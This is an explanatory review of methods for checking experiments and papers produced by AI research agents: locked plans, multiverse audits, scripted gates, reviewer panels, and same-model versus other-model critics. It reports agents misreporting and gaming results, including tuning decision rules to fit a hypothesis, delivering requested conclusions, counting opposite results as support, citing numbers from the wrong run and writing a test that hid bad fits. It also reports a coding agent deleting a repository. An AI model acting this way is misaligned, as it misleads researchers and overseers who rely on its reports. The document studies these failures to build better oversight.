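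Most of this carries over to experiments that agents run, where the decision rule deserves particular attention. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the one that best fit the hypothesis. One of the agents then used rules that counted either of two results as support in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20. A plan that fixes the statistical test but lets the agent decide afterwards what counts as success would not have prevented this.

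### Agentic Multiverse Analysis

A "multiverse analysis" runs every defensible version of an analysis to see whether the conclusion holds. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) built a multi-agent system for this, called Agentic Multiverse Analysis, and applied it to ten published studies from a management journal. The system audits studies that already have data and results, but its central steps are still the most complete published example of agents reviewing an analysis before they see its estimates.

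The design grew out of a pilot in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed because they made different reasonable choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. After reading written reviews from other agents, 42% changed a measure, but the results remained almost as spread out. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread, mostly because the agents imitated them. On trading volume, 87% of the dollar group switched to shares and 68% of the share group switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao concluded that a system should list the choices systematically and have a separate agent judge them.

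For each study, one agent first drafts a file with the published claim and the numbers to reproduce, and a person reviews it. To pass the first of four gates, a reproduction agent must then recover the published estimates to within 15%. In practice, the estimates matched almost exactly. A third agent lists every plausible option for each decision in the analysis, including options it suspects are wrong, and is told not to judge them. It listed 138 to 266 options per paper.

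A validation agent rates each option against three fixed criteria. The option must measure the same thing as the paper's claim, be statistically appropriate to the design, and not duplicate another option. Of 1,857 options across the ten papers, the agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. It also selects the combinations to run, usually 100 to 250, and chooses the method for calculating significance before any new estimate exists. At the second gate, a script confirms that every option has a verdict, that the number of combinations is within bounds and that the plan includes the significance method.

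Another agent writes and runs the code. At the third gate, a reviewing agent compares the code with the approved options and recalculates three randomly chosen results. Errors that make the results untrustworthy block the work until the code is fixed. The fourth gate requires scripts to generate every number in the final report.

The code reviews found five blocking errors and 41 major ones across the ten papers. Most were ordinary programming faults, but two would have produced plausible but misleading numbers. In one, an agent had labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test. In the other, an agent had built a placebo test (a test where the true answer should be zero), but the real effect contaminated it. The reviewing agent caught both before humans reviewed the same material.

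The validation agent's rulings had larger consequences for the conclusions. In one study, whole regions had received the treatment, but the authors grouped the observations into smaller units when they calculated significance, which can overstate how much independent evidence there is. The validation agent rejected this grouping and selected another method. Under that method, 95% of the valid analyses still found an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were statistically significant.

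It is harder to tell whether the rulings were right. Gao and Xiao repeated the procedure with a model from a second company. The two models gave the same verdict on 221 of 334 matching options, and the overall conclusions agreed for six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance method. In the fourth, the second model did not propose controlling for existing trends in the groups, and the published conclusion held in 46% of analyses, compared with 10% in the original run. Choosing an analysis in advance stops an agent from selecting it by its result, but the agent can still choose a poor one. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the lists of options from several models.

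One of their cases also shows that an analysis can change after the gate. For the first study, the code review led to different comparison dates for a significance test, because the true date of the policy change fell inside many of the original comparison windows. The reason is sound, but the change moved the two p-values from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006, at a stage when the code has normally already run. Gao and Xiao disclose both sets of values, and any system that amends a locked plan should do at least that.

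Assessing a paper cost $28 to $96 and took a median of about three hours of agent time. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten papers without known errors are too few to estimate how often the system raises false alarms.

### Reviewing a question that an agent chose

In Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the review starts one step earlier, with the question itself. A person sets only a broad area, societal problems that open data can help to study. The research agent, running on GPT-6.1-sol, writes at least 15 candidate questions and puts each through six checks:

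- Does the study really need the new technology it features?
- Has someone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the problem?
- Does the main result follow from definitions or from how the data came about?
- Can public data confirm any judgments made by an AI?
- Is the technology available for this study?
- Which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer?

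The last check is a good test of whether an experiment is worth running. But the research agent applies all six checks to its own candidates, and nothing enforces them.

The agent then sends its five best candidates, without its scores, to a critic running on a different model, GPT-6-astra. In each of five runs, the critic raised between 21 and 26 points at a cost of about $2. The research agent adopted about three quarters of these points at least in part, but the critique never changed which question the agent chose, perhaps partly because the rules barred the agent from using the critic's ranking as a reason to adopt or reject a candidate.

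In every run, though, the critique changed how the agent would measure or compare things, and several of the changes were standard design corrections. One run gained a control that used only images, because the boundaries in the reference data nearly revealed the answer. Another run would now test satellite data against a strong baseline of terrain and water maps. In a third, on crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same map, so the map's errors would have affected both. It switched to farmers' declarations, but a later reviewer found that these were being used both as the truth and as the labels for auditing it, so the design was still circular.

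That reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5.5, receives the first draft with all its records. It reruns the study's calculations, checks that the plans came before the results, and compares the claims with the evidence. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five runs. Its 40 findings were mainly about interpretation, and the research agent accepted 29 fully and 11 in part. The only critical finding concerned the run on satellite data, which aimed to match wetlands with similar water conditions. In the planned controls, shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement, without following a rule for qualifying such claims that the agent had written before seeing the results. The reviewer could catch this because the controls and the rule were in the record, with dates. After the review, the paper stated that an improvement due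 to the satellite data "was not established".

Fujimura also preregistered the evaluation of the system. The plan listed a digital fingerprint of every file and specified five runs after a pilot, with none left out. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run and drop the last planned run, and reported the change as a deviation. Because the original plan is on record, readers can discount the evidence accordingly.

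The study had five runs and no ablations, so it cannot show how much the critic or the reviewer improved the papers. AI models did all the grading. In 19 of 20 outside reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design, a weakness that the six checks and the critic were supposed to prevent.

### Ranking ideas is a different task

Some well-known systems have agents criticize proposals before any experiment, but for another purpose. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) generates hypotheses for researchers, mainly in the life sciences. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and picks winners through simulated debates. The system uses most of its computation to check claims against the literature and databases.

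Ranking hypotheses in a tournament can help a laboratory decide what to study. But a ranking is relative, and the best of 50 hypotheses may still come with an experiment that lacks a control group. A review that decides which experiments run therefore needs a fixed standard, one that all the candidates could fail. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that the judge in these tournaments is usually a language model, so the winners may be the ideas most persuasive to that model.

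*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes closer to experiments. Its agents post proposed changes to a machine-learning program on a shared forum, where other agents criticize them before they use any computing time. Analyst agents rank the proposals by the size of earlier effects and favor little-explored directions. A second run with another seed must confirm any improvement small enough to be noise. Without comments between agents, the system did worse on all four tasks tested. The worst case was predicting how drugs bind to proteins in blood, where the correlation with the true values fell from 0.873 to 0.714. This test also removed comments on finished results, so criticism before the run may account for only part of the loss.

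The agents in AutoScientists try to raise a score, and a change can do so for reasons nobody has isolated. A search like this needs separate confirmation on new data, which Gao and colleagues provided for one result. They used a single dataset to develop a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, then froze the method and applied it to a benchmark of 217 datasets, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. A builder can combine such a search with a design review by letting agents rank ideas freely and then sending the winner to review.

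### Experiments built to refute the hypothesis

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim can fail. When an agent writes software, tests reject the wrong programs, so each attempt narrows the possibilities. An agent that analyzes a fixed dataset has no such check. It can vary the exclusions, the model and the statistical test, and each variation adds another plausible explanation. Only new experiments for which these explanations predict different outcomes can rule any of them out. Until such experiments are run, Fa and Culjak say, the agent's findings in empirical science should count as hypotheses.

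As a demonstration, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found a small but significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second found none (p = 0.855).

The two agents' results conflict less than they appear to. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, which falls within the second agent's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, so its result was not evidence against the first agent's estimate. A power check would have revealed this imprecision before the analysis ran. The example still supports the main argument, since each agent delivered the conclusion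 it was asked for.

Agents can already do part of what Fa and Culjak want. POPPER, a system they cite, designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis and combines the evidence while controlling the false positive rate. But it works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want the same effort to go into designing new experiments. This matters less in computational fields such as machine learning, where an agent can produce new data by running another program. There, a checking agent can propose the run most likely to disprove the claim, and the harness can require it.

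The shuffled data in Fujimura's wetland study was a test of this kind, and Gao and Xiao's agents ran another. One of their ten studies had assigned a treatment at random, so the agents could redraw the assignment by computer and repeat the analysis with no real effect present. The average estimate should have been zero but was about four-fifths of the published effect, which meant the published analysis was picking up a difference that existed before the treatment.

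For the training schedule, the checking agent might require runs that give the old schedule the extra training steps, and write into the plan that the claim fails if those runs gain as much. It has to set that condition before the results arrive, or the producing agent can explain them away. Passing such a test rules out only the rival explanations that someone thought to include. The second company's model in the multiverse study did not include existing trends among them, so its verdict on that paper was more favorable.

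## Checking code and results against the plan

After the plan passes review, an agent turns it into code and later turns the code's output into claims. Errors can enter at both points. Six checks cover this part of the experiment:

1. Compare the code with the plan.
2. Run the code in a clean environment.
3. Repeat the run.
4. Recompute the headline numbers from the raw output.
5. Test the controls.
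6. Match each claim to its evidence.

If an early check in the list fails, the later ones are pointless. There is no reason to rerun a program that implements the wrong method, or to check the wording of a claim whose number is wrong.

### Why scripts go first

As in Curie, most of these checks have a part that a script can handle and a part that needs a model's judgment. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system built around this division. Its 30 agents turn a study's finished results into a paper. They pass work to one another as files in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks each file before the next agent may use it. The rule is to "decide in code whatever code can decide". For example, a script rejects any comparison that an agent has labeled significant if its p-value is not below 0.05. Agents judge only what requires reading, such as whether a cited paper supports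 a sentence, and a script confirms that each of their objections quotes a sentence that is really in the paper.

A script takes almost no resources to rerun, and the producing agent's arguments cannot change its result. It also spares the checking agent from reading work that is plainly broken. In five runs, ScientistCrew's checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms, including one from a script that treated "not significant" as a claim of significance. A faulty script fails the same way each time, so a programmer can fix it once and add a test. The largest group of the 85 errors concerned page layout, so the total is less impressive than it sounds.

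### From the code to a repeatable run

A script can compare the code with the plan wherever the plan stores its settings as separate fields. Many mismatches are simple differences in such values. Among the 135 agent-written papers described earlier, Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite one that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and one that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The script has to take its list of expected runs from the locked plan, because a list copied from the program would repeat the mistake behind the "41/41" count described earlier.

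A checking agent, such as Curie's setup validator, should verify that the program implements the planned method. Another of the benchmark papers described a physical model with a term that the final simulation never applied, so the science would have been wrong even if every setting had matched the plan.

The second check runs the code in a container, a sealed package that holds the program and fixed versions of the software it needs. A script can decide whether the run succeeded, but it should check for more than crashes. OmniScientist, a system described below, also requires that the program loaded the real dataset from disk, because a program that processes a few rows typed in by the agent will run without crashing.

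The third check, which can be fully scripted, repeats the run. With the same seed, the results should agree within the tolerance set in the plan. With different seeds, the harness should store every result so that an agent cannot keep only the best.

### A real number from the wrong run

Suppose the paper on the new training schedule reports an average accuracy of 82.1% over five seeds, when the average was 81.2% and 82.1% was the accuracy of the third seed alone. A script that searches the output files for 82.1 would still find it, so the number would look genuine.

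Most unsupported numbers in the benchmark papers were of this kind. Some were standard deviations reported as averages, or baseline results reported for the new method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching for the value alone accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. They also searched for values they had made wrong by changing the last digits, and 88% of those matched something. A match is weak evidence because an agent's output files contain so many numbers.

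Their own script also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, then tests whether slightly different values would have matched equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It recognized 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. On claims not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the script and the model accepted were correct. This supports running the script first, then using the model to sort what remains for a person.

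A builder who controls the writing process can avoid the search. For every number the paper may print, an agent in ScientistCrew writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw results. The harness reruns the recipes whenever an agent edits the text. In the example above, the recipe would average the results from the five seeds and return 81.2%. The weak point is that a recipe can calculate the wrong quantity, so someone still has to read what each one computes. Nguyen and Bagci leave this to the human co-authors.

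It is unclear how much the recipes helped in their own tests. Two people checked 618 numbers in five finished papers and found one error, in a paper by a single agent without these checks. They found none in that agent's other two papers or in ScientistCrew's two. The studies were small, had tidy result files, and offered few chances to confuse one run with another.

### Controls with known answers

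Controls test the measurement itself. A positive control is a case where the experiment should find an effect, and a negative control is one where it should find nothing. In the training-schedule experiment, the old schedule can serve as the positive control, since it should reach roughly its published accuracy. For a negative control, the agent can shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network on them, which should do no better than chance on the test set. A much higher score would suggest that test pictures had leaked into training or that the scoring code was broken.

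Particle physicists use a positive control called signal injection, in which they add a simulated signal of known size to the data and check that the analysis recovers it. A script can run this test and compare the result with the range the plan allows. A checking agent has to judge whether the control resembles the real experiment closely enough to be informative, and whether the effect under study has contaminated it, as happened with the placebo test in the multiverse study.

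### Two audits against the execution record

The last check, matching claims to evidence, is the hardest to leave to a script, but code can do part of it. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a raw dataset, such as earthquake recordings or chest X-rays, into a paper. During this process, ordinary code twice compares the agent's work with the execution record.

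The first audit, the rigor check, comes at the end of the experiment. At least one program must have run successfully, and every reported number must appear in the output of a real run. If the agent reports several p-values, it must correct for all the tests it ran, including those it later dropped. The headline result must come from an analysis that the data supported. The second audit, the claim check, examines the draft paper. It checks the numbers against the record again, deletes overstatements that an agent listed beforehand, and undoes any stylistic edit that changed a number, a citation or a claim.

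In 36 runs on different datasets, the rigor check and an earlier check on the research idea sent work back 115 times. Only four runs got through without a rejection. The rigor check accounted for 87 of the rejections:

| Reason for rejection | Times |
|---|---|
| A non-significant analysis remained in the paper | 51 |
| The agent gave no verdict on its hypothesis | 21 |
| The leading result was missing or wrongly listed | 9 |
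| The agent reported no key numbers | 3 |
| A number did not appear in any output | 1 |
| Other | 2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that outright fabrication is rare, which fits the other evidence. But this audit looks for the number anywhere in the output, so it would accept most numbers from the wrong run. Several other conditions, including one on leakage, require the agent to write a statement, and code can confirm that the statement exists but not that it is true.

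The most common rejection is also based on a doubtful policy. The system moves any non-significant analysis from the paper to the log unless it is the leading result. This removed 67 of 332 analyses from the papers. The correction for multiple comparisons still counts them, which is an important safeguard, but readers never see their results. As written, the rule applies even when an agent has honestly reported a result as non-significant. A better rule would keep every planned analysis in the paper and require the agent to label it correctly.

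Enforcement was also incomplete. One of the 36 experiments did not exit through the rigor check but still ended in a finished paper, like the other 35.

### Claims that are wider than the experiment

When people audited the ScientistCrew papers and the single agent's papers by hand, the most common error they found was overreach, a sentence that claims more than the study tested. For example, one paper's abstract said that label noise "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression.

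ScientistCrew had a safeguard against this. One agent recorded in a ledger every claim the data supported, along with its evidence and scope, and an auditing agent compared the paper's sentences with the ledger. But the auditor matched a similar sentence about linear classifiers to a valid claim about logistic regression and accepted the wider wording. Without the ledger, the same auditor flagged the sentence.

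Nguyen and Bagci then had the ledger also record what the study did not test. With these limits, the auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences in the papers, up from three, and flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences, down from 24. A script that searched for the listed terms caught two of the five. The differences are small, and the researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the five sentences. The idea is still sensible, because an agent can list the limits most easily while it is reading the evidence.

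The auditors had scored better in an earlier test, finding all 11 seeded errors (five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims) in each of three attempts. Some of the seeded claims contradicted the results, for example by calling a non-significant difference significant. The exaggerated claims that people found in finished papers were subtler.

On the two tasks that both systems attempted, ScientistCrew and the single agent averaged the same 1.5 errors per paper, but ScientistCrew produced about ninety times as much text along the way. Those papers predate the rules on limits, and four papers are too few to show which system is better.

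### A review panel for particle physics

The most detailed published review procedure comes from particle physics, where large collaborations review an analysis several times before publication. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, imitate this process with a system called Just Furnish Context (JFC). Its agents take a short prompt, plan and carry out an analysis of archived collider data, and write it up. Most of the seven phases end in a review by separate agents, and only the initial exploration of the data relies on a self-check.

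The reviewers have different jobs:

- The physics reviewer judges the work as an outside expert would. It sees the research question and the work itself, but not the system's own rules or earlier reviews.
- The critical reviewer looks for faults, using the rules and the conventions of the field.
- The constructive reviewer suggests clearer explanations, additional tests and better methods.
- The rendering reviewer joins for the final document and checks that the figures, equations and references appear correctly.
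- The plot validator uses scripts to examine the plotting code and the data behind each figure.

The critical reviewer follows eight steps:

1. Concentrate on the risks of the current phase.
2. Grade every issue by severity.
3. Go through the field's conventions line by line.
4. Compare the work with published analyses and ask what a competing group would have that is missing here.
5. Check every figure against a 14-point list that covers labels, units and error bands.
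6. Judge whether each plot makes physical sense.
7. Compare the work with the output of earlier phases to see whether anything has become worse.
8. Identify problems that began in an earlier phase.

For each issue, the reviewer gives the location, the consequence and a suggested fix. Category A issues block the work, category B issues weaken the analysis, and category C issues are matters of style. An arbiter agent reads the work and all the reviews, settles disagreements and adds anything the reviewers missed. It can pass the work once no category A issues or unresolved category B issues remain. Otherwise it sends the work back for revision. If the problem is fundamental, it instead calls for a human decision or changes to an earlier phase, and an investigating agent can trace the problem to the phase where it started.

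If the plot validator finds a negative number of particle collisions, an efficiency above 100% or a fit that failed to converge, the fault is automatically a category A issue, and the arbiter may not downgrade it.

The system also hides the most important data from the analysis at first. This practice, called blinding, prevents an analyst from adjusting the method until the answer looks right. Agents develop the method on simulations and on data where they expect no signal. They then try it on 10% of the hidden data, and a person must approve the analysis before they use the rest. However, the coordinating layer is an agent, and blinding relies on the agents following an instruction not to look at the hidden data. The order of steps is therefore less secure than in Curie, where software controls the transitions.

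### What the physics reviewers caught and missed

In one analysis, JFC used data from the ALEPH detector at CERN to measure how sprays of particles split apart. In the first draft, it claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations "at high significance". The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and forced a revision, and the claim does not appear in the final version.

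Another analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, relative to the theoretical prediction, so a value of 1 means agreement. The first result on the hidden data was 0.34 ± 1.20. In the fit, the agent had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the main background, pairs of top quarks, although it had already measured this background in a separate sample. When it included that measurement, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. The reviewers had missed the problem when they accepted the fit, before the agents saw any hidden data.

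The correction was reasonable, but it came after the agent had seen a disappointing answer, and it moved the result toward the expected one. Both values agree with 1 within their uncertainties, so the low result was not itself a sign of error. An agent that looks for mistakes only when the answer seems wrong will bias its results even if every correction is sound. Moreno and colleagues do report both values.

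In the same analysis, the agent wrote its own test of how well the model fitted the data, but the test was faulty and made every fit look almost perfect, with p-values near 0.99. When the agent switched to the standard test, the p-value was 0.065, a narrow pass. Running the original test on a deliberately bad fit would have exposed the fault at once, so checks need negative controls too.

Some errors remained at the end. Of nine measured values that had published counterparts, eight were within two standard errors of them, partly because the agents' uncertainties were sometimes very wide. The ninth, which describes the lifetime of the Z boson, was off by 3.4 standard errors. In its report, the agent traced this to an imperfect correction for collisions that the selection had missed. As in this case, the agents often described a fault correctly under "limitations" but didn't fix it. Some figures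 also remained nonsensical despite the scripts and reviewers.

Moreno and colleagues show by example that such reviews can catch serious errors. They did not count the errors the reviewers missed, so they could not estimate recall, and they did not run the system without the reviewers.

### Sound calculations and unsound claims

An analysis can produce every expected file and a correctly calculated p-value and still fail to support its claim if test data leaked into training, the comparison with chance is invalid, or the claim goes beyond the data. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate checks on the run from checks on its claims in Brain Researcher, a system for analyzing brain scans. Before a program runs, code checks the request against the rules of the chosen tool. After the run, a review layer decides what the result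 can support. It marks each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred, and records which checks the claim passed.

In one case, the system combined 21 studies to compare social thinking in Euro-American and East Asian participants. The calculation finished and suggested that the two groups use a region at the front of the brain differently. The review layer blocked the claim because each group had only six to eight entries, when the recommended minimum is 17. The two groups' studies had also used different mixes of tasks. A technical check would not have caught either problem.

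The scientific layer can fail as well. A collaborating researcher had predicted that patients with schizophrenia would differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in the connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the analysis. It counted every significant result as support, including those in the opposite direction, so the prediction appeared to hold almost everywhere. The review layer did not catch the error. A person found it by reading the code and looking at the results.

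After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the prediction. Every comparison that used either of two common correlation measures supported it, and none that used two other measures did. The claim's status became "qualified". Chen and colleagues then added a check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis, and a warning whenever a general-purpose agent takes over. A builder could also send the work back through the earlier gates after such a handover.

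Chen and colleagues later tested the review layer on 60 constructed cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid claims and blocked none of the 5 valid ones; the other 39 called for a warning. With so few cases, a rule of thumb suggests that the true error rate could still be as high as 19% for accepting invalid claims and 60% for blocking valid ones. The cases were also standard examples, assembled after the sign error was discovered. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not measure how often flawed claims escape detection in real research.

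The table pairs the main types of error with the cheapest check that is adequate for each.

| Error | Cheapest adequate check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Settings differ from the plan | Script compares the configuration and logs with the locked plan | Correct settings in a program that implements another method |
| Code implements another method | Checking agent reads the code beside the plan | Subtle departures, and flaws in the plan itself |
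| Result depends on leftover files or software versions | Script runs the code in a clean container | Code that is wrong in every environment |
| Result depends on chance | Script repeats the run with all planned seeds | An error that every run shares |
| Number comes from the wrong run | Script recalculates it from the raw results | A recipe that calculates the wrong quantity |
| Measurement or statistical test is broken | Script runs positive and negative controls | Faults that the controls do not trigger |
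| Opposite result counts as support | Script compares the sign with the hypothesis | Hypotheses with no recorded direction |
| Non-significant result appears as a finding | Script compares the claim's label with the corrected p-value | Significant results with another explanation |
| Claim is wider than the experiment | Checking agent uses a list of what the study did not test | Wider terms that nobody listed |

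## Choosing who checks: the same agent or another model

Scripts cannot determine whether a program implements the planned method or whether a claim goes beyond what the experiment supports. For these checks, a builder can choose among four kinds of checker.

| Option | What differs from the producing agent | What can still hide an error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Only the instruction to check | The same context and the same model |
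| Fresh copy of the same model | The context | The same knowledge and habits |
| Different model | The context and the model | Mistakes that many models make |
| Several checkers | The number of readings | Mistakes that all the checkers make |

Two studies from autumn 2026 compare some of these options directly, one in programming and one in mathematics, so neither tests them on a scientific experiment.

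### What became of self-correction

In 2023, a method called Self-Refine had a model criticize and then rewrite its own answer, and its developers reported gains. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes less encouraging work that followed. Huang and colleagues found that models did not improve their reasoning when they tried to correct it without outside help, and often made it worse. Tyen and colleagues traced the problem to models' difficulty finding logical mistakes, which they could reliably fix when told where they were. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work that gave models outside evidence, such as a program's output, or trained them to improve over successive attempts.

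Part of the difficulty is that models handle their own text differently from text that comes from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4% of the errors in its own output that it had the knowledge to correct. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3%. In many cases, then, the model could have corrected the error but was not prompted to check for it.

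Newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often check themselves without being told to. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. When Qwen3 and DeepSeek models then judged their own finished answers, they gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that the spontaneous check had already caught most of the errors a second check could find.

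### Seventeen designs for coding agents

Zhang and colleagues compared self-checks with a separate critic for agents that write software. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Agents type commands into a computer to complete the tasks in Terminal-Bench, and repair real faults in existing software in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent attempted each task three times per design, and automatic tests graded the results. Without an added check, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

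| Design | Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost, as a multiple of no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | Same agent | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | Same agent | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Gate at the end | Same agent | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject the work |
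| Separate critic | Another model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The best of the eight gates rejected the agent's work without examining it, early enough to leave time for repairs. It added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, but at roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times the cost, because the agent had to resume work even when nothing was wrong. A gate that only prompted the agent to recheck its work early added 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 to 1.20 times the cost, so a self-check can be reasonable when no second model is available.

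More checking by the same agent sometimes did harm. One agent, told at the start to test its work, deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the task required, so the agent failed, although it had passed the same task without the instruction.

The critic started with an empty context. It received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own tests but not alter the work. In one task, the agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the agent's own tests passed. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL format had none. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed.

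On Terminal-Bench, even the weakest of the four critic designs nearly matched the best gate. On SWE-bench, the best critic and the best gate were 0.4 points apart, too small a gap to show which was better on so few tasks. The critic's advantage there was its lower cost.

Unlike the coding agents, the critic had a fresh context and ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. No design used a fresh copy of the coding agent's own model as the critic, so the study cannot show how much each difference contributed.

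A critic from the same model family as the agent was not consistently less useful, though the results for individual models are only weak evidence. Two of the seven coding agents ran on Qwen models, the same family as their critic. Averaged over the four critic designs, these two gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 5.7 for the other five. On SWE-bench, they gained 2.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the others.

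### One hundred olympiad problems

Tanveer kept the producing agent fixed and changed only the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three reviewers received the same solutions. Each reviewer either accepted a solution or rejected it with a written critique, and the producing agent revised each rejected solution once. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could grade all the answers.

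One reviewer was the same model as the producing agent. Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-range model from a different family. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself. Tanveer calls the same-model condition self-review, but the reviewer saw only the problem and the last part of the solution, so this was closer to review by a fresh copy of the model than to an agent checking its own work in the original context.

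| | Same model | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The reviewer from the other model family raised accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.0005). The same-model reviewer's gain of 6 points was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two reviewers (p = 0.238). The weak reviewer roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed without changing any final answers.

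The reviewer from the other family may have had higher recall than the table suggests, because a usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. But Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, so the result could reflect the particular strengths of gpt-oss-20b more than its family.

### When a check raises accuracy

The same-model reviewer had by far the highest recall, 85% against 56%, yet it helped less. A short formula explains why.

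Suppose a share e of the answers is wrong at first. The reviewer correctly rejects a share r of these, which is its recall, and the producing agent then repairs a share u of the rejected ones. Accuracy rises by e × r × u. The other answers, a share 1 − e, are correct. The reviewer rejects a share f of them, its false-rejection rate, and the revision damages a share d of those. Accuracy falls by (1 − e) × f × d. The net effect is

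gain = e·r·u − (1 − e)·f·d

Tanveer's counts give the following results:

- Same model: 0.48 × 41/48 × 9/41 − 0.52 × 18/52 × 3/18 = 0.09 − 0.03, or 6 points.
- Other family: 0.48 × 27/48 × 12/27 − 0.52 × 1/52 × 0/1 = 0.12 − 0, or 12 points.

Half of the six-point gap comes from missed repairs and half from damage to correct answers. Recall enters the formula only in combination with u. The same-model reviewer caught 14 more wrong answers than the other reviewer, but the producing agent repaired only 22% of the errors the same-model reviewer caught, compared with 44% of those the other caught. Of the 41 errors the same-model reviewer caught, the agent replaced 23 with another wrong answer and left nine unchanged. Some of the 14 extra errors may have been on problems the agent could not solve with any critique.

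The same-model reviewer looked fairly safe only because the producing agent ignored 15 of its 18 false rejections. The agent followed the other three, which all led to wrong answers. If it had followed all 18 with the same result, accuracy would have dropped to 43%, well below the level without any review.

The formula also gives the point at which the producing agent is accurate enough that checking lowers accuracy. With the same-model reviewer's rates, the gain falls to zero when about 24% of the initial answers are wrong. If only 10% were wrong, the reviewer would lower accuracy by about three percentage points. This assumes the reviewer's rates stay the same as the producing agent improves, which they may not.

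A reviewer's own test score is a poor guide to how often it will repair wrong answers and damage right ones. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku-4-5, that each scored 803 out of 1,000 on a multiple-choice test. Both then reviewed answers by a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had 786 right. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 93 answers and damaged 66, raising the score to 813. Haiku-4-5 repaired 98 but damaged 122, lowering the score to 762. It is safer to try each candidate on a sample of the agents' own work with known answers, and to count repairs and damage.

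### Fresh context or different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to separating the two effects. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five seeded errors, and reviewers looked for the 150 errors under ten conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Reviewer | F1 |
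|---|---|
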